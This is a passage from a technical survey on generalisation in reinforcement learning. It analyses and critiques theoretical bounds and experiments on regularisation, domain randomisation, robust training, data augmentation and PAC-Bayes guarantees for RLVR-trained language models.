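The proof treats the episodes as independent but not identically distributed. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, independence follows from drawing the random numbers before any policy acts on them. In this proof, the sample consists of states visited during learning, and the policy in episode 500 depends on the previous 499 episodes.

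Part of the result would hold without independent samples. Each new state still comes from the current policy's distribution given the past, so standard inequalities for such sequences give a similar rate for one fixed value function. But the theorem needs the bound to hold for every function in the class at once, and the Rademacher argument for that requires independent samples. A version of the argument for dependent data uses a different complexity measure, which can be much larger.

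### The size of the combined bound

The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The bound in Theorem 3 is twice the sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic bounds. An extension covers a reward that changes by at most φ for any state and action. The table gives each term for episodes of 100 steps, 5,000 training episodes, four actions and δ = 0.05.

| Term in the bound | Source | Value in the example | Shrinks with more episodes? |
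|---|---|---|---|
| 2L_sH·W(p₀†, p₀) | different starting states | 200 L_s·W(p₀†, p₀) | no |
| 2H²L_s(L_p + 1)·W(p†, p) | different transitions | 20,000 L_s(L_p + 1)·W(p†, p) | no |
| 2L_ΠH√(2 log\|A\|) | policy drift | 333 L_Π | no |
| 4 Σ Rademacher complexity | capacity to fit the sample | up to about 1,650 with 48 states | yes |
| 6H²√(log(4H/δ)/(2T)) | chance in the sample | 1,799 | yes |
| H(H + 1)φ | different rewards (extension) | 10,100 φ | no |

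The figure of 1,650 comes from applying the standard bound for a finite class to the number of possible policies. There are 4⁴⁸ of these, since each of the 48 states can be assigned any of four actions.

The chance term alone is 1,799. This is below 5,050, the largest possible empirical risk, but the return over 100 steps lies between 0 and 100, so deployed risk cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore vacuous as a guarantee about deployed risk. Reducing the chance term to 100 would take about 1.6 million episodes, and the drift term would remain.

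The reward-shift term, H(H + 1)φ, is also much larger than necessary. The best attainable return and the policy's return each change by at most Hφ, so the shortfall changes by at most 2Hφ. For φ = 0.01 and H = 100 steps, this limit is 2, while the reward-shift term is 101.

All of these quantities involve the true optimal values, which nobody knows for a realistic task. Qian and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses the agent's learned values instead, which adds a term of 2Hε if the learned values are within ε of the true ones. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest learned value never loses anything by its own estimate, so its estimated training risk is zero however badly it behaves. The usefulness of this estimate then depends on ε, which the developer can't measure without the true values.

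### Taxi and Cliff Walking

The experiments use two tasks small enough to calculate the true values exactly, by working backwards from the last step. In Taxi-v3, which has 500 states, a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives them to another. In Cliff Walking, the agent has to get from one corner of a 48-square grid to another along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall.

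Qian and colleagues trained a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. To explore, the agent chose some actions at random, and it gradually reduced their share over the first 3,000 episodes. The training environment also replaced 10% of the agent's actions with random ones, while the deployment environment replaced none. The team ran each configuration with five random seeds.

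The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1, but the rewards in the experiments fall outside this range. For Cliff Walking, dividing them by about 100 and shifting them brings them within it. On that scale, the measured gap for the plain DQN is about 2, compared with 1,799 for the chance term in a 100-step episode.

The random actions also change the rewards, because a random step over the cliff is penalised. When the agent walks along the edge, one in four random actions goes over the cliff, so the expected reward per step is −1 in deployment but about −3.5 in training. The difference is largest, at 7.4 points, when the agent deliberately steps off. The reward-shift extension therefore applies rather than Theorem 3, and with φ = 0.074 the extra term is about 750.

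### Regularisation

The first hypothesis is that *regularisers*, which discourage a network from fitting its data too closely, reduce the gap. The most detailed results are for ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Gaps and rewards are measured in each task's own units.

| ℓ2 strength | Taxi gap | Taxi reward | Cliff Walking gap | Cliff Walking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 ± 22.9 | −42.8 | 206.7 ± 26.5 | −96.3 |
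| 10⁻⁷ | 16.2 ± 5.6 | −22.2 | 162.7 ± 16.8 | −41.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 ± 6.8 | −15.0 | 206.7 ± 46.3 | −41.8 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 27.0 ± 25.0 | −13.5 | 167.8 ± 12.8 | −41.7 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.2 ± 5.7 | −18.1 | 204.5 ± 24.5 | −41.9 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.1 ± 5.7 | −16.2 | 150.1 ± 18.1 | −43.2 |

The strongest penalty produced the smallest gap in both tasks. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, the 95% interval for the improvement is roughly 23 to 90 points in Cliff Walking and −8 to 48 in Taxi, so the Taxi result could be due to chance. Both results also come from the best of five settings.

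Stronger penalties did not consistently work better. In Taxi, the weakest setting did almost as well as one 10,000 times stronger. In Cliff Walking, two of the five settings did not change the gap, although both weaker and stronger settings narrowed it. All five still raised the reward by over 50 points, so the penalty evidently helped the agent learn the task whether or not it narrowed the gap. The correlation between gap and reward is moderate, with coefficients from −0.32 to −0.56, although Qian and colleagues describe it as strong.

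The theory also probably doesn't predict any benefit from an ℓ2 penalty. The class of functions in Theorem 2 consists of the *true* optimal values of the actions that possible policies would choose. A DQN's choice depends only on which action has the highest estimate, and halving all the estimates leaves that choice unchanged. A network with small weights can therefore represent practically the same policies as one with large weights, and the Rademacher complexity in the theorem stays the same. The penalty may still affect which of those policies training finds, but the bound doesn't cover that.

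Two other regularisers are layer normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer, and weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction. Layer normalisation worked better in Taxi, and weight normalisation worked better in Cliff Walking.

### Domain randomisation and larger shifts

The second hypothesis is that domain randomisation reduces the gap. It did so in both tasks, especially in Cliff Walking.

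The third is that larger shifts increase the gap. Qian and colleagues trained agents with 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of their actions replaced by random ones, then deployed them all with no actions replaced. The gap rose with the percentage. This agrees with Theorem 1, in which the transition term is proportional to the percentage. If a share ε of actions is random, the training transition rule is a mixture with weight 1 − ε on the deployment rule and ε on a random move, so the Wasserstein distance between the two rules is ε times a constant. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's term for starting states, because these were the same throughout.

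An appendix repeats the tests for a special case of the risk that uses the states an optimal policy would visit. It reports a "negative correlation" between the resulting gap and the size of the shift, and calls this consistent with the main experiments. Taken literally, that contradicts the third hypothesis, but the wording is probably a slip. An earlier version of the paper, which used this special case as its main measure, reports a clear positive correlation between gap and shift, and a negative one between *rationality* and shift.

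A rising gap still doesn't show that the larger shifts did more harm in deployment, because the gap is an absolute difference and also rises when the training risk exceeds the deployed risk by more. That may have happened in Cliff Walking, where the best possible return without random actions is −13. If the rewards in the table come from deployment, the plain DQN fell short of the best return by about 83 points. A gap of 207 is then possible only if the shortfall in training was larger, at around 290.

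This shift should do little harm to an agent that has learned well. With 10% random actions, the best route in training stays one row further from the cliff. That route takes two extra steps in deployment, so an agent that had mastered the training task would have a deployed risk of 2. Most of the measured gap must come from incomplete learning, the old states in the training average, or both.

### Which component changed

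All of these results concern the total gap. Qian and colleagues infer that regularisation reduces the intrinsic part from the term it is supposed to affect in the theorem. They could have checked this, because in tasks this small the middle term of the decomposition can be calculated exactly, since the state distributions and the true values in training are both known. Even without that calculation, the agents trained with no random actions isolate the intrinsic part, because their training and deployment environments are identical and their extrinsic gap is therefore zero.

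The rest of the series can't separate the components, because raising the share of random actions from 10% to 70% changes the distance to deployment, the states the agent visits during training and how well it learns.

It is unclear whether domain randomisation reduces extrinsic or intrinsic irrationality. The paper's second hypothesis derives the benefit of randomisation from Theorem 1, the extrinsic bound, but the conclusion lists randomisation with regularisation as a way to reduce *intrinsic* irrationality. Theorem 1 gives only qualified support for the benefit, because it compares deployment with a single training rule, and randomisation reduces the distance only if it moves that rule closer to deployment. For example, varying the share of random actions evenly between 0% and 20%, instead of fixing it at 10%, would not change the average rule or its distance from deployment. The theory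 has no term for the variety of environments that domain randomisation adds.

In a lay summary, Qian and colleagues recommend certain regularisation methods and more diverse training environments. Their experiments on two small tasks give some support for both, but do not support choosing between them based on which component is larger. A follow-up, *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026), applies the idea to language models. It further divides the estimation error into parts due to a finite number of candidate answers, a finite number of prompts and imperfect checking of answers.

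## Which interventions reduce which component

To show which component an intervention reduces, a study has to measure all three risks for policies trained with and without it. If the study reports fewer, deciding which component fell depends partly on an argument about how the intervention works. The study needs to include the training risk because an intervention can reduce a component while raising the training risk by the same amount.

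### More levels and more episodes

Training on more levels from the same generator makes the training sample resemble the training distribution more closely, and a routine that works on only one level adds less to the total reward. In CoinRun, increasing the number of levels from 100 to 16,000 cut the larger network's gap from 32.8 points to 0.2 with no extra training steps. Zhao and colleagues cite this study and two others from 2018, on mazes and continuous control, and report that all three found better generalisation with more training seeds.

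Extra levels are easy to add if a program generates them, but expensive if each one is a scan of a real building. In the worked example, 3.5 of the 19 points came from training in only 200 buildings. If that error falls as 1/√m, training in 800 buildings would halve it, removing 1.75 points. CoinRun's gaps did not follow this rule closely, so it is only a rough guide. The 13.5 points from distribution shift would remain, just as training on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place did not teach agents to look for it elsewhere.

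More episodes on the same levels reduce only the error from too few episodes per level, which was 2 points in the example. Longer training can still be worthwhile if the agent hasn't finished learning, because it lowers the training risk, which lowers the deployed risk even if the gap stays the same.

### Weight penalties and normalisation

A penalty on large weights makes it harder for a network to react sharply to small details, such as a scratch on one building's lobby wall. The agent is then less able to memorise levels, which should reduce the sampling component. The penalty may also reduce the shift component, because a smoother policy changes its actions less when the observations change slightly, and the bounds on shift are proportional to that sensitivity.

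The measurements don't show which effect is larger. Qian and colleagues found that the strongest penalty gave a smaller total gap in both of their tasks, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that limiting the weights mainly helped agents keep learning. For agents that act on images, *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2023 result by Li and colleagues that suitable normalisation improves generalisation. The usual reason for assigning these methods to the sampling component is therefore theoretical. The difficulty in using them is mostly tuning, since a penalty that is too strong stops the network from learning the task.

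### Smaller and compressed policies

The union bound grows with the number of policies that training could have produced, so a shorter description of the policy gives a tighter bound. Suppose the developer can compress the trained policy to 10,000 bits, with a compression method chosen before training. With 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000\,\log 2+\log(2/0.05)}{2\times 100{,}000}}\approx 0.19$$

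This guarantees that the compressed policy's true success rate is within 19 points of its training score. But if the compressed policy takes the same action as the original in every state, all its risks are unchanged, so compression has improved the guarantee without reducing the sampling component.

Training a smaller network from the start changes what the agent learns, but can make it generalise worse. When trained on 500 CoinRun levels, the smaller network had a generalisation gap of 27.4 points, compared with 18.9 for the larger one, which also solved more new levels. A developer with limited training levels therefore has little reason to expect a smaller network to help.

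### Better simulators

A more accurate simulator moves the training distribution towards the deployment distribution. The makers of the delivery robot could measure the friction of real floors, the delay in the motors and the noise in the laser, and correct the simulator to match. In the earlier smoothness bound, halving the Wasserstein distance halves the largest possible shift component.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, errors that recurred at every step did far more damage than a displaced start, so such errors deserve attention first.

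The two house-search experiments give mixed evidence on realism. The more realistic houses were the better training set in one, but real scans were among the weaker sets in the other. Training environments that resemble deployment seem to help only if the agent can also learn well in them. Realism may also slow the simulator down. If each episode takes four times as long to compute, the same compute budget allows only a quarter as many episodes, which can raise the training risk or the sampling component.

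*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a common practice in which engineers build a simulator close to the real system, calibrate it against measurements, and then randomise whatever remains uncertain.

### Domain randomisation

The makers of the robot may know that some floors are wet but not how many. With domain randomisation, they train the policy on many randomly varied floors. Chen and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained a robotic hand this way, randomising friction and object appearance.

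The earlier braking example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Braking late fails on 30% of wet floors and no dry ones, while braking early fails on 10% of each. Suppose the robot can't detect a wet floor and half the floors in use are wet.

| Share of wet floors in training | Policy learned | Training risk | Deployed risk | Shift component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Brake late | 3% | 15% | 12 points |
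| 50% | Brake early | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Randomisation removes 12 points of shift but raises the training risk by 7, so the failure rate for customers falls by only 5 points. If just 10% of customers' floors are wet, the second policy fails 10% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. Braking early is the better choice in training whenever more than a third of the training floors are wet, so randomising over too wide a range produces an overcautious robot.

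A policy with memory can avoid much of this risk. The robot could brake gently once at the start of a delivery, observe how far it slides and choose its braking accordingly. If the test works perfectly and takes no time, the deployed risk is 5%.

#### A guarantee for the average policy

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They model the simulator as a set of M environments, one of which matches the real world exactly. Each training episode takes place in one of them, picked at random, and the agent isn't told which. They assume unlimited simulation and a training method that finds the policy with the highest average return. They then bound the *sim-to-real gap*:

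$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

This is the best attainable return in the real world minus the policy's return there. It is the deployed risk, with the shortfall in return as the loss, and not the generalisation gap its name suggests, because it contains no training score. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same formula but says it involves the policy's value during the simulation phase, which would be a different quantity.

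The central step of the proof is short. Suppose some policy π̂ falls short of the best return by at most C in every environment of the set. Let π_DR be the policy that domain randomisation finds, and ν(real) the probability that a training episode uses the environment that matches reality. Then

$$\nu(\text{real})\,\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\text{shortfall of }\pi_{\text{DR}}\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\text{shortfall of }\hat\pi\right]\;\le\;C$$

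The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, so a single environment's share can't exceed the average. The second holds because π_DR has the highest average return. Dividing by ν(real) gives a gap of at most C/ν(real), which is MC if training samples all M environments equally often.

What remains is to find a policy π̂ that does well everywhere. Chen and colleagues construct one that first experiments to find out which environment it is in and then acts accordingly, which is why the theorem needs policies with memory. If every two environments differ clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the gap grows only as a power of the logarithm of the horizon H. Without that condition, it is at most of order

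$$D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}$$

where D, the *diameter*, limits the expected number of steps that the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks as the episode gets longer. They also prove that, for some sets of environments, every policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH) in one of them, so some growth with M and H is unavoidable.

The guarantee is weak for episodes of ordinary length. With 10 environments, a diameter of 10 steps and a hidden constant of 1, the bound falls below H, the largest possible gap, only after about 1.7 million steps. At ten commands a second, that would take almost two days of driving. The robots of Jestel and colleagues had 512 steps.

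Assuming a finite diameter also rules out accidents that the robot can't undo. A robot that tests the friction at the top of a staircase may never get back up. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H, so the guarantee is useless where developers may need it most.

#### The price of a wide range

Friction can take any value in a range, so no training episode will match the real floor exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore replace ν(real) with the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one, and assume that similar environments give similar returns.

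Suppose the designers sample friction uniformly between 0.2 and 1.0, and count values within 0.05 of the true one as close. The close values cover 0.1 of the 0.8-wide sampling range, so the probability of drawing one is 1/8 and the factor 1/ν is 8. Doubling the width of the sampling range doubles the factor. With five independent parameters, each with a 1/8 probability of being close, the factor is 8⁵ = 32,768.

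This factor arises because the policy maximises an average. When the real environment makes up a tiny share of that average, training can greatly reduce return there for a small improvement elsewhere. The theorem assumes unlimited simulation, so the factor doesn't measure a shortage of samples.

Training on a finite number of levels is a separate source of error. If levels vary in one parameter, about 12,500 of 100,000 random levels would be close to the real one, but if they vary in five, only about three would be. A network may still do well if it can generalise from more distant levels, so these counts do not determine how many levels training needs.

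Calibration reduces both penalties. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* defines the training objective for any prior over the simulator's parameters, and the short proof above also holds for any prior. If measurements justify a prior that puts half of its probability close to the real environment, the factor is 2 however many parameters the simulator has.

#### Measurements on robots

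Muratore and colleagues' tests on real ball and pole devices are strong evidence that randomisation reduces deployed risk. Controllers trained without randomisation solved the task in simulation but almost always failed on the real devices, so randomisation probably helped by reducing the shift component.

In Jestel and colleagues' navigation experiments, training on four map types instead of one lowered success on open maps by only 0.4 points, perhaps because one policy can do well on every type of map. By contrast, in Garcin and colleagues' moss-and-lava mazes, agents trained on random levels solved only about half of those levels.

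Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning with multiple tasks and domains* (2020), finds that training in several domains improves performance across domains, but that combining their gradients may destabilise learning. This may be because a batch with mostly dry floors pushes the robot to brake later, and the next batch, with mostly wet floors, pushes it to brake earlier again. Zhao proposes learning a separate update in each domain, then moving the shared policy as close as possible to all the resulting policies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action distributions. In a variety of control tasks, this improved final training reward and robustness to changed conditions.

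### Worst-case training

*Robust* reinforcement learning replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary picks the most harmful conditions within fixed limits, and training looks for the policy that does best against it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\text{adversary}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{return}\right]$$

In the braking example, the adversary would make every floor wet, so the robot would learn to brake early even if only 10% of floors in the generator are wet. Its failure rate would then be 10% on any mix of wet and dry floors, so the shift component would be zero when that mix changes. If deployment matches the generator, the failure rate would be 7 points higher than without the adversary.

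The protection covers only the changes that the adversary can make. A robot trained against wet floors may still drive into a glass door.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) shows both limits in simulated aircraft. The task is *deconfliction*, which means flying a drone to a target without getting too close to other traffic. In one form of robust training, an adversary contributes a fixed share of every action. As that share rose from 10% to 40%, the training reward fell and varied more across ten runs.

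They then tested robust policies from several methods against *spoofing*, an attack none had trained against, in which false satellite signals make the drone misjudge its own position. Ordinary training without an adversary did better than several of the robust methods. One robust policy, trained to choose similar actions for all observations within a set distance of the true one, failed almost every mission. Smoothing a policy against one kind of change may therefore do nothing for another, but the comparison may be unfair because this policy trained for only 40 or 100 episodes (the paper states both figures).

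### A curriculum of attacks on an aircraft

Panda and colleagues' own method exposes the drone to attacks that get gradually stronger. It uses the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which is the difference between the critic's estimate of a value and a revised estimate made one step later. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a starting policy against an adversary that contributes 10% of each action.
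2. Alter the drone's observations, within a limit ε, in the direction that does the most harm.
3. Update the critic so that the distribution of its TD errors stays close to the previous stage's distribution in Wasserstein distance, and then update the policy.
4. Raise ε by 0.25 and repeat, from ε = 2 to ε = 5.

This took an extra 2.35 hours on one graphics card and adds no computation in flight.

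In the first test, the attack shifted the drone's apparent position by a constant amount. Each test consisted of 100 episodes, and a mission counted as a success if the drone reached its target within 500 steps, even if it collided with something on the way. The adapted policy succeeded in about 99–100% of missions at every traffic density, compared with 20–24% for the best robust alternative. In the second test, the attack made obstacles seem further away than they were. Most policies still reached the target, but the adapted one had the highest rewards, and its median number of steps was up to 22% lower than that of the best robust alternative.

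Panda and colleagues chose between the policies at ε = 3, 4 and 5 by testing them under a constant spoofing offset, so the constant-offset attack was not entirely new to them. The three policies had similar average numbers of conflicts, so this choice can hardly explain a difference of 75 points. A more serious concern is that they leave tests with independently trained seeds to future work, so the result may depend on one unusually good training run.

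#### The bound behind the curriculum

Their Theorem 2 uses the decomposition of Wang and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the expected return under a new attack and the average training return is at most

$$\underbrace{C\,d_{\text{TD}}}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{\text{Rad}+C\,\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\delta}}}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Here d_TD is the Wasserstein distance between the TD errors under the new attack and those in the last training stage, Rad is a Rademacher complexity, n is the number of episodes and c is a limit on the return. A second version adds the distances between successive stages and compares the final policy with the curriculum's starting policy. The curriculum is meant to reduce the shift term, since a policy that has trained against many attacks may respond to the next one much as it did to earlier ones.

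The proof of the shift term appears to contain an error. It requires the distance between two transition rules to be at most a constant times the distance between the resulting TD errors. The standard inequality gives the reverse bound, because reducing each transition to a single number can make very different distributions look alike. For example, if a critic in a deterministic environment correctly predicts a return of 10 from one starting point and 0 from another, its TD errors are zero in both cases, so d_TD is zero even though the returns differ by 10.

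The constant C also depends on how sensitive the critic and the reward are to a change of state. Panda and colleagues estimated these sensitivities from pairs of neighbouring samples. With these estimates, C is about seven times larger for the robust starting policy than for ordinary training. By this measure, the same shift could do more damage under robust training.

The success rates are evidence that the curriculum helped under spoofing, but they are deployed scores. Attributing the improvement to the shift component would also require each policy's score under its training conditions.

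### Adaptation on deployment data

A developer can also continue training on data from customers' buildings. Those buildings then become the training distribution, and the shift component disappears if they are a random sample of the buildings in use. A new sampling component replaces it and may be large because there are few real buildings. An agent that retrains in 30 buildings could memorise them, much as the CoinRun agents memorised 100 levels.

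Keeping the simulator-trained policy as a starting point should limit this. That policy can serve as the PAC-Bayes prior, since the makers fixed it before they saw any customer data, and the penalty stays small if adaptation changes the policy only a little. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Feng and colleagues that an approximate simulator reduces how much real data an agent needs, because it rules out some poor actions in advance. The drawback is that the robot has to act in real buildings while it is still making mistakes, or learn from a log with limited coverage.

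#### Preparing to adapt

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Training produces a shared starting point θ, and the agent adapts it to each task M_i to get a policy φ_i. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the average training return minus the expected return on new tasks ("OOD" means out-of-distribution). With n training tasks and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

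$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\underbrace{\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,Q)}}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}}_{\text{shared starting point}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{n}}}_{\text{adapted policies}}\right]$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and deployment distributions of tasks, and I is mutual information. The first term does not depend on the number of tasks. The second measures how much the starting point reveals about the particular training tasks and normally shrinks as n grows. The third measures how much each adapted policy reveals about its own task.

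Liu concludes from the third term that some bias remains even with unlimited tasks and no shift, but the gap can be zero even when a bound on it is not. The term also looks unnecessary. The agent adapts to the task at hand both in training and in use, so a robot that memorises each building during adaptation will also memorise the customer's building, and its performance there won't suffer. For a given θ, the expected return after adaptation depends only on the task, so an ordinary bound for n sampled tasks applies, and that bound needs only the second term.

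The shift term can be very loose. If 10% of floors are wet in training and 50% in use, the divergence is 0.37 and the term is 86% of the largest possible return, compared with a shift component of 12 points in the braking example. The term is infinite if training includes any kind of task that never occurs in use, as happens when a developer randomises over too wide a range.

#### More tasks without more relevant ones

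Liu therefore analyses separately the case where training is broader than deployment. Imagine that tasks come in pairs and a coin toss decides which one of each pair training uses. Let f_i be the difference in return between the two tasks of pair i, counting only those that belong to the target. With U_i as the result of the coin toss and n_target as the number of relevant training tasks, the bound is the average over target tasks and training sets of

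$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{target}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sqrt{2\,I(f_i;U_i)}}{1-\gamma}$$

where the information is conditional on the set of tasks. The sum runs over all n tasks but the divisor counts only the relevant ones. Suppose 20 of 100 training tasks are relevant, so the bound is 5 times the average term. Adding 900 unrelated tasks makes it 50 times the average term, and the bound gets worse unless that average falls at least tenfold. Liu warns on these grounds that more training tasks may fail to improve generalisation without a proportional increase in relevant ones.

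The formula supports a milder version of this warning. Provided the information is calculated separately for each set of tasks, a pair in which neither task belongs to the target adds nothing to the sum, because f_i is zero however the coin lands. The average then falls about as fast as the multiplier rises. Unrelated tasks therefore leave the bound roughly unchanged unless they make θ better or worse, though the result is purely theoretical. For the delivery robot, a thousand simulated warehouses would help in offices only to the extent that both require the same skills.

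Liu also analyses training that adds random noise to every update, which should reduce the sampling component by hiding details of individual tasks. With a single parameter, each update adds a term of the form log(1 + α²v/κ²) to the information, where α is the learning rate, v the variance of the gradient and κ the standard deviation of the noise. If κ equals α√v, the term is 0.69, and doubling κ reduces it to 0.22. The noise also makes each update less accurate. The terms add up over training, so a long run can still end with a large bound.

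### Data augmentation

*Data augmentation* changes the agent's observations during training but not the underlying state or the reward. For a robot with a camera, the developer might crop each image, change its colours or paste in a new background. If customers' walls have different colours from those in the simulator, random recolouring imitates the shift and should reduce the shift component. Even if the colours match, recolouring can stop the robot from recognising individual training buildings, which would reduce the sampling component.

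The type of alteration therefore matters. DrQ, one of the algorithms compared in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, shifts its training images by a few pixels. This makes the agent less sensitive to small displacements but does not expose it to new colours or backgrounds, and DrQ usually generalises poorly when those change.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that keeping the encoder's output similar in training and deployment is the most important way to reduce the generalisation gap when the images change. Augmentation with new backgrounds encourages this similarity by training the agent to act alike on the original and altered images. Similarity isn't enough, though, because an encoder that gives the same output for every image has no shift but gives the agent no information about the image.

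Augmentation can also remove information that the task requires. If blue doors mark delivery points, random recolouring hides which doors they are. Augmentation can interfere with learning too. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Hansen and colleagues that found problems with augmentation in deep Q-learning and reduced them by tying the results for augmented images to those for the originals. Image augmentation also cannot prepare the robot for a slippery floor, because it does not change the simulated physics.

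### The interventions compared

The last column shows where only theory supports the choice of component. "Partly" means that experiments show an effect on performance but don't isolate the component.

| Intervention | Component it should reduce | Evidence | Side effect or cost | Theory alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More levels | Sampling (too few levels) | CoinRun gap fell from 32.8 to 0.2 points | Real sites are expensive | No |
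| More episodes per level | Sampling (too few episodes) | Concentration bounds | Computing time | Yes |
| Weight penalties and normalisation | Sampling, perhaps also shift | Smaller total gap in two small tasks | Too strong a penalty prevents learning | Yes |
| Smaller network | Sampling | Larger gap than a bigger network on 500 CoinRun levels | Learns the task less well | Yes, and the CoinRun result goes against it |
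| Compression after training | Neither, if behaviour is unchanged | Tighter bound in a calculated example | Policy may get worse | Yes |
| Noise in updates | Sampling | Bound for meta-reinforcement learning | Less accurate updates | Yes |
| Better simulator | Shift | Mixed results in house search | Measurement, slower simulation | Partly |
| Domain randomisation | Shift | Success in mazes rose from 3.3% to 76.7%; real ball and pole controllers mostly worked | Higher training risk, more levels needed | No |
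| Worst-case training | Shift, within the adversary's limits | Ordinary training beat several robust methods under an unforeseen attack | Lower training reward, overcaution | Yes |
| Curriculum of attacks | Shift | 99–100% success under spoofing, against 20–24% | 2.35 hours of extra training | Partly |
| Adaptation on deployment data | Shift | Proof that a simulator reduces the real data needed | New sampling error, mistakes in real use | Yes |
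| More tasks in meta-training | Sampling, if the tasks are relevant | Information-theoretic bound | Effort spent on unrelated tasks | Yes |
| Data augmentation | Shift if it imitates the change, otherwise sampling | Small image displacements did not prepare DrQ for new colours and backgrounds | Can hide useful information | Partly |

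## The decomposition in language model training

The decomposition also applies to language models, with prompts as levels and generated answers as episodes. The model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. As in Procgen, the transitions are deterministic, so two answers to the same prompt differ only because the model picks its tokens at random.

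The reward usually comes after the last token. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running generated code against tests. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the risk is one minus the accuracy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

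### A guarantee for checked answers

Zhu and colleagues use PAC-Bayes to bound the sampling error in RLVR. The bound grows with the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. It doesn't include the bits needed to describe the original model, because that model is the prior.

To deal with the random choice of tokens, they draw the randomness first, as Wang and colleagues do for simulated environments. Adding a random number to the model's score for each token and writing the token with the highest total makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

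$$\text{accuracy on new prompts}\;\ge\;\text{training accuracy}-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where m is the number of training prompts, n the number of answers to each, and C the compressed size in bits of the change to the model. The 1 in the first bracket covers the error from too few prompts, and the 1/√n covers the error from too few answers.

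The bound is only useful if C is small, so they train in three stages:

1. Train a *teacher* by RLVR, using an add-on to the original network that is large enough to learn the task well.
2. Train a *student* whose add-on has only 3,984 adjustable numbers. The student writes answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.
3. Round each number to one of five values and compress the list.

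For mathematics this gives 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. That is about 0.017 bits for each of the 456,285 training problems, so the student's add-on can store almost no memorised solutions.

To save computing time, Zhu and colleagues measure training accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts, with 64 answers to each. This adds a subsampling penalty of √(log(3/δ)/(2 × 4,096)) and changes the 2/δ in the main formula to 3/δ. At δ = 0.05, the prompt penalty for mathematics is

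$$\sqrt{\frac{7{,}726\log 2+2\log 7{,}726+\log 60}{2\times 456{,}285}}\approx 0.077$$

or 7.7 percentage points. The answer penalty is an eighth of that, since n is 64. The same calculation for all four domains gives the following penalties, in percentage points.

| Domain | Training prompts | Compressed size (bits) | Prompts | Answers | Subsampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
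| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The totals agree with the published results for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. In every domain, the prompt penalty is larger than the other penalties. It is smaller for SQL than for the other domains because the SQL dataset has about five times as many prompts.

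The compressed students keep only 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. But a larger, standard add-on gave vacuous bounds on the same model, and training the small add-on by RLVR without a teacher lowered the guarantee by 15 points on average.

The prompt penalty assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful for the SQL dataset because its 2.5 million questions concern only 16,583 databases. The penalty of 3.3 points is reasonable for new questions about those databases, but a customer will usually have a new database. If databases are the unit of sampling, m falls to 16,583 and the prompt penalty rises to 41 points.

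The other assumption is that the original model is independent of the training prompts. Many of these prompts come from public datasets that predate Qwen3.5, so the model may have been trained on some of them before RLVR began. The student could then do better on those prompts than on new ones, and the bound would not account for the difference.

### Guarantees for other distributions

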